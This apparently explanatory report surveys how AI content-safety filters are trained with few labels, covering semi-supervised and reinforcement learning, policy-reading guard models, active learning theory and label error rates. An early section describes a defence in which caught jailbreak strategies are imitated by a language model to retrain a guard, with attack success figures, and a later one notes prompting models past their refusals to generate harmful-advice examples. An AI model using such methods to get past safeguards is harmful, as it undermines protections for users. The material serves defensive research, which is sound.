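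A language model with 70 billion parameters received the caught example, summarised how it worked, and wrote a similar attack aimed at a different harmful request. The team made 1,000 such attempts per strategy. They then trained Llama Guard 2, an earlier guard model from Meta, on the caught examples, the imitations and ordinary user queries from WildChat, and reset its threshold so that the refusal rate matched the original system's.

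Averaged over three chatbots, the success rate of new attacks of the same six types fell by 99.6%. The team also tested variants that kept each strategy but changed its form, as an attacker might after encountering the new filter. Success on those fell by 93.6%, so 6.4% of the original success rate remained, 16 times the 0.4% that remained for the familiar attacks. Because the variants still used the same six strategies, these results don't show how the filter would handle a seventh.

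The imitations made a clear difference. When the team only repeated the caught examples until the training set was equally large, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar attacks and variants. With 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Which model wrote the imitations mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

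The guard model's earlier training also mattered. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules that block prompts containing certain patterns. With one example of each attack, these rules reduced familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than Llama Guard 2 did. Llama Guard 2 could generalise better because Meta had already trained it to recognise harmful requests. The six examples were added to all the labels used in that training.

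The false-alarm results need some caution. The harmless queries used in training and those used to measure refusals both came from WildChat, and Peng's team note that the guard may have partly adapted to that source. As in the probe study, the harmful and harmless training items had different origins. Nearly all the attacks were machine-generated, and the harmless queries came from real users. Ordinary chat also contains few long or oddly formatted requests, so the results are a weak guide to how often the new filter would block harmless requests of that kind, which a developer would want to know.

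The method also can't start until an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues say it suits cases where each failure does little damage, but may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause serious harm.

### Adding unlabelled text

A company that runs a chatbot has few labels but plenty of unlabelled text. In semi-supervised training, the filter supplies provisional labels for that text itself. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tried three versions of the idea. The simplest, FixMatch, minimises

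$$\ell = \ell_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u} \mathbb{1}\big[\max q(u) > \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}(u),\, p(A(u))\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. For each of $M$ unlabelled texts $u$, the filter estimates the probabilities $q(u)$ of "harmful" and "harmless" from a lightly altered copy. If the larger probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the filter uses that answer, $\hat{q}(u)$, as a label. Otherwise, it skips the text for now. For each text it keeps, the loss $H$ penalises the filter for giving a different answer, $p(A(u))$, on a heavily reworded copy, $A(u)$, so the filter learns to give the same verdict on different wordings of the same request.

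A confident mistake can become a training label. The two other versions guard against this by checking whether the filter has scored the same answer highest throughout training. One of them, MultiMatch, also trains three classifiers side by side and compares their answers.

The reworded text has to stay harmful. A common method is to translate the text into another language and back, but Dinută and colleagues found that this often changed too little or altered the meaning completely. They instead instructed two small language models to find the potentially harmful phrases and replace them with others that kept the intent.

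The filter was DeBERTa, a model with about 180 million parameters. The F1 scores below are for harmful prompts from the WildGuard dataset.

| Human labels used | Labels alone | With unlabelled text (MultiMatch) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| 77,013 (all) | 0.870 | – |

This comparison isolates the effect of adding labels unusually well, because the model and the test stay the same. Going from 200 labels to 2,000 raised F1 by 0.080, and adding another 75,000 raised it by a further 0.042. With 200 labels, using the unlabelled text raised F1 by 0.047, more than half the gain from 1,800 extra labels. Judging a chatbot's responses was harder. The full set of 34,038 labels gave an F1 of only 0.721, and the best result with 2,000 labels was 0.709.

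The gains did not always carry over to other data. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation test set, the filter scored 0.659 after training on 2,000 labels alone, but 0.585 when MultiMatch added the unlabelled text. Dinută and colleagues point to the model's small size and the use of one dataset for both labelled and unlabelled texts. Training on more text from one source can make a filter fit that source more closely.

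Taking the unlabelled text from WildGuard also made the task easier than it would be in practice. WildGuard was compiled to cover many kinds of harm, so it contains plenty of harmful prompts. In real traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, nearly all the provisional labels would be "harmless". The team also drew the 200 labelled examples equally from both classes and set aside 8,557 labelled prompts for validation.

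### Getting more from each label

All the filters so far learn from a label by moving their answer closer to it. Reinforcement learning lets a reasoning model write out many attempts at the same example and uses the label to grade them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, applied this to three tasks at Meta. The model receives the policy and a piece of content, reasons through the policy step by step, and gives a verdict. It does this $N$ times for each example, and each attempt gets a reward $R_i$. The training signal is how far the reward lies above or below the average for that example:

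$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and six out of eight attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then gets $+0.58$ and each wrong one $-1.73$, and training makes the first kind of reasoning more likely and the second kind less so. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the label teaches the model nothing. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal, and on one task 61 well-chosen examples did as well as all 677.

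A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on a few hundred examples (661 for one task and 200 for another) often matched or beat the same model trained the ordinary way on tens of thousands. The main measure was recall at 90% precision.

Needing fewer labels is important because Meta's labels are slow and expensive to produce. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers then take a couple of months to train, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of these labels need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. A method that works with a few hundred could start from the examples policy staff have already labeled.

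Part of the gap may come from label quality. The reinforcement learning examples were high-quality and sampled in the same way as the set that defines the correct answers. If the tens of thousands of examples used for ordinary training were noisier or came from a different mix of content, ordinary training was at a disadvantage unrelated to the algorithm. Outsiders can't check this because Meta's data are internal.

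More computation can also replace some labels. On one task, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.17 with 8 attempts per example to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. A larger batch size, meaning more attempts per model update, raised the same measure from 0.18 to 0.81. A developer with the same labels but the wrong settings could easily conclude that a few hundred labels are far too few.

Liu and colleagues also used supervision beyond the verdict labels. When they rewarded little besides correct verdicts, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. They added rewards for keeping to a format, for reasoning at a suitable length, and for reasoning consistently with the policy. They checked that consistency with a second language model or, in some cases, human annotations. On one task the full set of rewards raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.60, though the error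 ranges overlapped. The training therefore used many machine judgments of the model's reasoning for each human label.

### Filters that take a written policy

The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy instead of new training labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends it when a risk is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when a developer lacks the examples to train a classifier.

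Developers who download gpt-oss-safeguard pay nothing for labels, but labels still went into making it. OpenAI built the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for matching the judgments of human experts. The model learned from those judgments how to apply a policy, and it can use that skill on policies it has never encountered.

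OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the model shows roughly how much that kind of training adds. In an internal test, each model judged a text under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the same model before the safety training. GPT-5 with reasoning, a much more capable general model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Requiring every verdict to be right lowers the scores. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The training made less difference on the 2022 moderation set, which has a single verdict per text, raising F1 from 80.4% to 82.9%.

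On that same 2022 set, the filter from Dinută's team reached 0.659 with 2,000 labels. Some of the difference is due to size, since their model was less than a hundredth the size of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. But their model had also learned WildGuard's definition of harm, while gpt-oss-safeguard used OpenAI's policies, which are close to the ones behind the test labels. Labels made under one policy are much less useful under another, and using a written policy avoids that problem.

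OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, but it gives no figures, so the size of their lead is unknown. Trained classifiers also remain in use because they need less computation. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all the computation. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. A policy-reading filter used this way still depends on a trained classifier, because it never examines content the small classifier doesn't pick out.

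Newer models have made filtering faster. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents, which act as well as write. The filter stores policies in an editable tree, selects the branch that applies, and judges the case under that branch's policies. This takes 240 milliseconds on average, and the filter judged 93.72% of 7,033 test cases correctly.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models of up to 8 billion parameters on records of agents' actions. The training data include cases where changing the policy or the agent's behaviour can change the verdict, so a model that ignores the policy text will get some of them wrong. The 4-billion-parameter version was 89.30% accurate on one benchmark of user-defined policies and 71.82% on another. Because accuracy varies this much, a developer can't tell from published scores how well such a filter will apply a new policy,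 and has to label some cases to find out.

### When harm takes an expert to recognise

Most of the filters above look for content that an ordinary reader could recognise as harmful. Bad medical advice is harder to recognise, because the same sentence about stopping a medicine can be right for one patient and dangerous for another. The UK AI Security Institute needed a filter for such advice in a trial where 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, or, in a control group, their hobbies. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes how the filter performed. *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*, a case study by Pareto, the company that organised the labelling, describes how the labels were produced.

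Doctors, therapists, career coaches and other professionals wrote the grading rules and graded 6,707 pieces of AI-written advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). Two experts graded each piece independently, making at least 13,414 judgments in total, and a third stepped in if they differed by more than one level. Seriously harmful examples were the hardest to get because models such as GPT-4o often refused to write them, so Pareto had to explain the purpose of the research in the prompts and generate extra examples.

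With only instructions, Llama 3.1 8B separated safe from harmful advice with 77% accuracy. Training on these thousands of expert labels raised that to 96%, three points above the 93% that GPT-4o, a larger model, reached with instructions alone.

The 96% applies to an easier task than the filter's real one. Levels 0 and 1 counted as "safe" and levels 3 and 4 as "harmful", while level 2, where experts would find it hardest to decide, was left out. In the trial, the filter had to handle every reply GPT-4o produced, including the borderline ones. A version of the filter that had to give the exact level was right 70% of the time.

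During the trial, the system replaced any flagged reply with a new one before the participant saw it. Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the flagged replies afterwards and judged that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. The review covered only flagged replies, so it can't show how many harmful ones the filter missed, although Pareto concludes that none reached participants.

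### The label counts side by side

The table lists the labels used to train or adapt each filter. It excludes the labels used to build the underlying models and those used for validation and testing.

| Method | Human labels | Synthetic labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt on PaLM 62B (Mozes) | 80 | none | F1 of 0.77 on remarks that fooled a classifier; BERT with 24,000 labels: 0.67 |
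| Probe for harmful content (Sawtell) | 15, with harm and source mixed up | none | weighted F1 of 0.87; GPT-4o without examples: 0.82 |
| Probe for attempts to change a chatbot's behaviour (Sawtell) | 55 | none | weighted F1 of 0.92, level with GPT-4o |
| Imitations of caught attacks (Peng) | 1 caught example per strategy | 1,000 attempts per strategy | attack success down 99.6%; on variants, 93.6% |
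| Semi-supervised training (Dinută) | 200 | provisional labels on up to about 77,000 texts | F1 of 0.795; all 77,013 labels: 0.870 |
| Semi-supervised training (Dinută) | 2,000 | provisional labels on up to about 75,000 texts | F1 of 0.856 |
| Reinforcement learning (Liu) | 200 to 661 | machine grades for the reasoning | often equal to ordinary training on tens of thousands |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | none for a new policy | none for a new policy | F1 of 0.829 on the 2022 moderation set |
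| Harmful-advice filter (Luettgau) | up to 6,707, each from at least two experts | none | 96% accuracy without borderline cases; untrained: 77% |

The two semi-supervised rows can be compared directly with each other and with the full-data score because they share a model and a test. PaLM's soft prompts at 80 and 2,000 labels can be compared with each other for the same reason. In the other rows, the test items allow a fair comparison with a rival filter, but the rival usually differs in size or had no training on the task. Scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other. An F1 of 0.77 on remarks chosen because they fooled a classifier may reflect a better filter than a weighted F1 of 0.87 on two sources that are easy to tell apart, and a fall in attack success can't be converted into either F1 score.

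## Which examples are worth labelling?

In most of the experiments so far, people labelled examples drawn at random or taken from a ready-made dataset. In active learning, they use the current filter to help choose which examples to label next, as Yoon and colleagues did in their rounds of labelling the tench pictures.

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train the filter on the labels collected so far.
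2. Score a large pool of unlabelled items with it.
3. Use the scores to choose a small batch, often 10 to 50 items.
4. Have people label the batch, add it to the training set and go back to step 1.

The loop ends when the budget runs out or the filter stops improving. Scoring takes only computation, so the pool can be far larger than a team could label by hand.

### How to choose a batch

Uncertainty sampling picks the items whose scores are closest to 0.5, because a label adds little when the filter already classifies an item confidently and correctly. But the 50 items it picks may all be versions of the same borderline insult. Diversity sampling avoids this by spreading the batch across the pool, for example by grouping similar items and taking a few from each group. When harm is rare, though, most groups contain only harmless items, so most of the labels go to them. A team can also label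 the items with the highest scores. This finds harmful examples fastest, but they tend to be the ones the filter already detects.

Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, combine uncertainty with the search for positives. If $f(x)$ is the filter's score, their rule ranks items by

$$
a(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - |0.5 - f(x)| & \text{if } f(x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{if } f(x) < 0.5 \end{cases}
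$$

Suppose the pool holds six items with scores of 0.97, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.47, and there is money for two labels. Uncertainty sampling picks the items scored 0.48 and 0.47, and a rule that takes the highest scores picks those at 0.97 and 0.90. The combined rule picks those at 0.55 and 0.70, which are probably positive but still in doubt.

Zaher and colleagues built their rule for image search, where a user might be looking for a rare plant. In one of the test collections, the median species accounts for 0.01% of the images. Each search began with one positive and five negatives, and the user labelled ten images per round for up to 25 rounds. The researchers report that their rule gave better classifiers than the alternatives and found a wider variety of positives. They argue that plain uncertainty sampling does badly when positives are this rare, because nearly everything close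 to the boundary is negative.

Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *SIEVE*, trace part of this problem to treating a score of 0.5 as the boundary between classes. A filter trained mostly on harmless items often gives harmful ones low scores, so the two classes can mix at scores far from 0.5. Their method estimates the threshold that would cause the fewest errors, then selects items near it for labelling. On five filters for selecting web text by topic or quality, it needed less than a fifth as many labels as random sampling. GPT-4o supplied those labels, so the result shows how well a small model can learn to copy GPT-4o, which is easier to measure than agreement with a safety policy.

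### A threshold on a line

The case for active learning is clearest in an artificial example. Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1, the scores are spread evenly, and every message above some unknown cut-off is harmful. The developer wants to misclassify at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of messages.

Random labels show only that the cut-off lies between the highest harmless message and the lowest harmful one. With $n$ labels, neighbouring labelled messages are about $1/n$ apart, so an error of 1% takes about 100 labels. A developer who can choose which messages to label starts with the one in the middle. If it is harmful, the cut-off is in the lower half, and the next label goes to the middle of that half. Each label halves the remaining interval, so after seven labels its width is 1/128, or 0.8%.

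$$
N_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{chosen}} \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}
$$

Reaching an error of 0.1% takes about 1,000 labels if the examples are picked at random, and about 10 if the learning algorithm picks them. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, call this the textbook example, and it explains much of the enthusiasm for active learning. The example assumes that every label is right and that a single cut-off separates harmful from harmless perfectly.

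### What noise takes away

One wrong label at the start sends the search into the wrong half, and later labels from that half can't correct the error. Among 100 randomly chosen examples, a wrong label far from the cut-off would stand out against its neighbours.

Random mistakes are fairly easy to correct. If raters err independently 10% of the time, the developer can ask five of them about each message and use the majority answer. The search then takes 35 labels instead of seven, and all seven steps go the right way about 94% of the time. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy explain that the large reduction in labels remains whenever labels are wrong at random with a probability safely below one half, provided that the filter can learn the best possible rule. Asking five raters doesn't help if they all misread the policy in the same way.

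Items on which labels are almost evenly split cause the most trouble. If 51% of raters would call a message harmful, finding out which side has the majority takes on the order of 10,000 labels, and choosing examples cleverly does not reduce that number. The same limit can apply even with perfect labels if the filter is too simple for the policy. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary, so if the true boundary is curved, correct labels on either side of it will seem to contradict each other.

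Let $\nu$ be the error rate of the best filter of the kind being trained, and suppose the developer will accept an error rate of $\nu + \varepsilon$. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that in the worst case any active learner needs on the order of $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened this bound and set it beside the known one for random labels:

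$$
N_{\text{chosen}} \gtrsim d\,\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{random}} \gtrsim d\,\frac{\nu}{\varepsilon^2}
$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the filter is. For a linear probe it equals the number of adjustable parameters, so $d$ would be 897 for the probe that Sawtell and colleagues trained. With $\nu = 10\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the bounds are $100d$ and $1{,}000d$, leaving out constant factors. Choosing which examples to label can therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of about ten. But halving $\varepsilon$ now quadruples the number of labels, whereas on the noise-free line it took only one more.

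In the construction behind the bound, most of the traffic is one easy item, and the rest is items whose labels are nearly evenly split. An active learner saves labels by skipping the easy item after a label or two, but it still has to work through the split items as any other learner would.

For nearly two decades it was unclear whether every type of classifier could benefit in this way. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that it can, and that the leading term in the number of labels shrinks by a factor proportional to $\nu$. This is encouraging for rare harms, because if the best available filter gets only 0.1% of all traffic wrong, the formula allows a roughly thousandfold saving. But the saving applies only to the leading term, and a developer in that position also needs a very small $\varepsilon$, at which the other terms may matter more.

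In practice, choosing which examples to label has saved far less than the line suggests. When Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a filter to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, choosing the examples let them use less than a third of the labels with no loss of accuracy. With a simpler version of their method, they needed between 40% and 82% of the labels on five standard datasets, and the error rate was sometimes slightly lower and sometimes slightly higher than with all the labels.

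Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recovered the large savings in labels by letting the classifier decline to answer. Declining counts as slightly less of an error than a coin flip would on average (0.49, say, instead of 0.5), so the classifier no longer has to find out which way the evenly split items lean. For a threshold on a line, the number of labels then grows only with the square of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whatever the noise. Filters with two thresholds already decline in this sense when they send doubtful items to a stronger classifier. This saves labelling effort but adds work for as long as the filter runs, because something still has to judge those items.

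### Finding rare harms

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system is an early example of active learning in a working safety filter. In each round, Markov and colleagues scored a large random sample of production traffic. They then chose some items to label at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some that scored close to 0.5. The random items kept part of the training data similar to real traffic. The team left out diversity sampling because it took too much computation. Instead, they grouped items using information attached to each one and weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times larger than another got only ten times the weight.

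To measure the benefit of choosing which examples to label, one experiment trained two filters, both starting with the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, each filter got about 2,000 more labelled items from a pool of 500,000, picked at random for one filter and deliberately chosen for the other.

| Content | Share of random items | Share of chosen items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
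| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Any forbidden content | 3.4% | 40% | 12 |

Random selection would find about one hateful threat in every two batches of 2,000 items, while a single chosen batch would contain about 13. The filter trained on chosen items improved more in every category, and up to ten times as much in the rare ones. Because the team tested all three kinds of selection together, the results don't show how much of the gain came from picking items with high scores and how much from picking uncertain ones.

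Drawing the items from OpenAI's own traffic also mattered. In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. A filter trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 on self-harm in production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this only to 0.086, but a further 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.621.

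Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, varied the prevalence of abuse directly. They used two labelled datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and one of tweets, to build pools of 20,000 items in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They hid each label until the selection rule picked that item. The filter was a small pre-trained language model. They started it with 20 labelled examples and added 50 at a time.

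When 5% of the pool was abusive, uncertainty sampling needed 220 labels on the Wikipedia comments and 300 on the tweets to reach 90% of the F1 that the same model reached with all 20,000 labels. Most of that reduction comes from pre-training, since random sampling also needed only a few hundred labels. On the Wikipedia comments, uncertainty sampling needed 100 to 150 fewer labels than random sampling at 5% and 10% abuse. Its advantage over random sampling was smaller when half the pool was abusive. Uncertainty sampling also did better than two diversity methods.

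On the Wikipedia comments at 5% abuse, at most 2,000 chosen labels gave a better filter than all 20,000, with a peak F1 of 0.855 against 0.807. The chosen sets drifted towards equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments, while the full set was 95% harmless. A developer with all 20,000 labels might get much of the same benefit by giving the abusive examples more weight. This drift seems to conflict with the warning from Zaher and colleagues about boundary items, but the prevalence is very different. A pool with 1,000 abusive comments can keep supplying doubtful ones that turn out to be abusive, whereas a pool of the same size would contain only two abusive comments at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

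### Google's confusable pairs

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, used a more recent method from Google to train language models to detect unsafe ads, such as clickbait. The method also searches for doubtful items, but it looks for pairs of similar ads that received different labels.

The process starts without human labels. A language model labels a huge collection of ads from a description of the forbidden content. The system then clusters similar ads, separately for those labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model's labels are probably unreliable. The system picks pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels from each overlap and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritises those that cover more of the collection, so the batch is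 diverse as well as uncertain.

Each round uses a random part of the expert labels to test the current model and the rest to train the next one. The rounds continue until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder task, using two small versions of Gemini with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowdworker labels per task. The models trained on expert labels used about 400 to 450 examples on the easier task and about 250 on the harder one. All the figures below are Cohen's kappa.

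| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

When a few hundred labels replaced 100,000, the larger model's agreement with experts rose by 56% on the easier task and 65% on the harder one. The smaller model did about as well with either set, perhaps because it was too small to learn the distinctions the experts made. No model agreed with the experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with each other, and all had stopped improving after five or six rounds. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger production models, for which Google gives no detailed results.

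It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing the examples, because the expert-labelled sets also had better labels, and about 40% of their examples were positive, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled examples. A fairer test of the selection method would have given experts a few hundred randomly chosen ads with a similar share of positives. Krause and Chang strongly emphasize label quality. They found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement was above about 0.8, although the harder task still improved with agreement just below that, at 0.78.

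The test items came from the same confusable pairs as the training items. This makes the test harder than ordinary traffic and probably makes the crowdworkers look worse than they would on typical ads. It also favours the expert-trained models, which were trained on this sort of case. The selection method can also miss harmful ads. If the first model confidently labels some kind of harmful ad as benign, and no similar ads are labelled harmful, those ads form no overlapping clusters and no expert sees them.

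Expert labelling takes more work than the number of training examples suggests. Two experts rated each example, and the test sets added 250 examples for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. In total, the easier task required at least 1,300 judgments and the harder one about 800.

### When choosing adds little

It is hard to beat random sampling with active learning when the examples have already been filtered in another way. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first used a language model to filter 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 about immigration, then took a sample for people to label, aiming for about 40% hostile comments. In this pool they compared two uncertainty methods and two diversity methods with random sampling, using up to 530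 labels. None was reliably better than random sampling, although one uncertainty method was slightly ahead in most comparisons. Random sampling found plenty of hostile comments because the pool contained so many.

They also tested whether a developer needs to choose which comments to label. Human labels for the 530 chosen comments cost $44, while labelling all 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28. On three of the four base models, classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels were better than those trained on the human labels, and on the fourth they were about equal.

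Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a confidence above 90% in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels. A filter with two thresholds, which sends only its doubtful cases to review, would therefore leave more of its mistakes unreviewed if it were trained on the machine labels. Hakimi and colleagues still needed people to label the 1,200 comments they used to check the classifiers.

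### The first positives

The loop can't start until the filter has been trained on a few harmful examples. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding five by random labelling takes about 5,000 labels, which would use up many budgets before the filter can help choose what to label.

Kirk and colleagues picked their first 20 comments using keywords. This takes little effort, but it favours explicit abuse, and they acknowledge that the abuse in their datasets is mostly explicit anyway. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write the first examples for categories such as self-harm. Their prompts varied the narrator, the type of text and the writing level, and told the model to avoid the phrase "self-harm", so that the filter would have to learn more than the name of the category. Later, when they added twice as much synthetic text as they had real training data, with labels taken from the prompts, the filter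 got worse.

In *Learning Rare Category Classifiers on a Tight Labeling Budget*, Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues (2021) started with as few as five labelled positives and a pool of images, 99.9% of which were irrelevant. They combined active learning with provisional labels from the model itself, and handled the errors in those labels with training methods designed for very unequal classes. On a tight labelling budget, this was significantly more accurate than earlier methods for the same labelling effort. Someone still has to find the first five examples, and they influence which others the active learning loop finds. If all five show one variety of a harm, the model may take a long time to find the other varieties.

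### Skewed samples

Chosen examples do not represent the traffic they came from. In OpenAI's experiment, 40% of the chosen examples were forbidden content, compared with 3.4% of random ones. A developer who tested the filter on the chosen examples would badly misestimate its error rates, so the test set has to come from a separate random sample or from a sample with a known correction for how it was chosen.

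The skew can also harm training. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that some early active-learning methods might never reach the best filter, even with unlimited labels. If the filter is confidently wrong about some kind of message, these methods never select those messages for labelling, so the filter never gets the labels that would correct it.

Their remedy is to give every item some chance of selection. The learner labels item $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and, if it does, counts the item $1/p(x)$ times in training. Suppose a team labels every message that scores above 0.5 and a random 1% of the others. Each labelled message from the low-scoring group then counts 100 times, and the weighted average error equals the true average error in expectation. The weights also make the estimate less stable, because a single wrong label in the low-scoring group counts 100 times too. *Low-Shot Validation*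 (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) applies similar weights to testing and can estimate F1 on rare categories from as few as 100 labels, with a typical error of about 0.07.

### Hard cases and wrong labels

The items that a filter classifies with low confidence are often hard for people to classify too. A loop that keeps selecting them for labelling may collect more wrong labels than random sampling would. Kirk and colleagues add that such items can take longer to label and be more distressing to read.

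Markov and colleagues looked for wrong labels by splitting their training data in two, training a model on each half and having it score the other half. They flagged every example where the model disagreed with the label and audited a random sample. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged examples.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested how much damage errors near the boundary do. Uy added wrong labels to three small datasets of numerical measurements, on tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope, making errors either equally likely everywhere or more likely on hard cases. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by one to two percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly). On the tumour data, errors concentrated on hard cases reduced this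 advantage more than evenly spread errors did, but this was not so on the other two datasets. Even with 30% of labels wrong, uncertainty sampling was never worse than random sampling when averaged over the whole range of label budgets.

That is more reassuring than the theory would suggest, although artificial errors on small tables may not represent well how people misread a safety policy. But on the telescope data, uncertainty sampling with 120 clean labels improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered recall at every false-alarm rate Uy had set in advance, by 3.2 points at 1% and by 9.2 points at 10%. The filter may learn little from labels near a score of 0.5 about how to rank items around a stricter threshold. Most developers set their thresholds by the false-alarm rate, so choosing examples this way could raise accuracy while making their filter miss more of what it should catch.

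## How often are safety labels wrong?

Uy chose how many labels to corrupt before training. In a real training set, nobody knows the share of wrong labels, because measuring it requires a second, trusted set of labels. Researchers' indirect estimates for safety data range from about 2% to about 20%, and much of that variation arises because their methods count different things.

### What agreement between raters implies

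The simplest way to estimate how often safety labels are wrong is to have several people label the same item and see how often they disagree. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers judge about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, an average of 3.34 times each. The workers agreed 81.68% of the time. They marked 55.36% of the pairs unsafe, so two workers answering at random in those proportions would agree 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is about 0.63.

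The remaining 18% is not an error rate. If a pair has one right answer and two workers disagree about it, only one of them is wrong, and if both are wrong they agree. Suppose each worker errs independently with probability $e$. Then

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8168$$

which gives $e \approx 0.10$. On this reckoning a single worker's label is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of three workers about 3% of the time. An earlier release of the dataset, with 30,207 pairs, had only one worker per pair, so anyone who trains on it gets the higher rate.

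These estimates are too low if workers misread the instructions in the same way, and too high if some of the disagreement comes from reasonable differences in judgment rather than mistakes. We can't tell which is the case from agreement figures alone.

Agreement also falls when people have to make finer distinctions. When the BeaverTails workers ranked answers by harmlessness, they agreed only 60.91% of the time. *SafeAtlas-VL* grades risk on five levels, and when human judges compared two items from the same level, they found the risk equal in 67.6% of cases.

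### Comparing labels with their neighbours

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for wrong labels without collecting new ones. They converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and assumed that a text and its nearest neighbours share the same true label, so the neighbours' labels can be treated as extra ratings of that text. The method estimates how often labels are wrong from how often two or three neighbouring labels agree. This is similar to the equation above, but with separate error rates for harmless and harmful texts. The method then flags the labels that conflict most with those around them.

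Across 11 sets of labels, the method flagged an average of 6.16% of labels as wrong. The table shows five of these sets. The other six cover further attributes of the Civil Comments collection, such as insults and threats, and the method flagged between 2.2% and 5.7% of the labels in each.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong | Harmless items labelled harmful (estimate) | Harmful items labelled harmless (estimate) |
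|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.8% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

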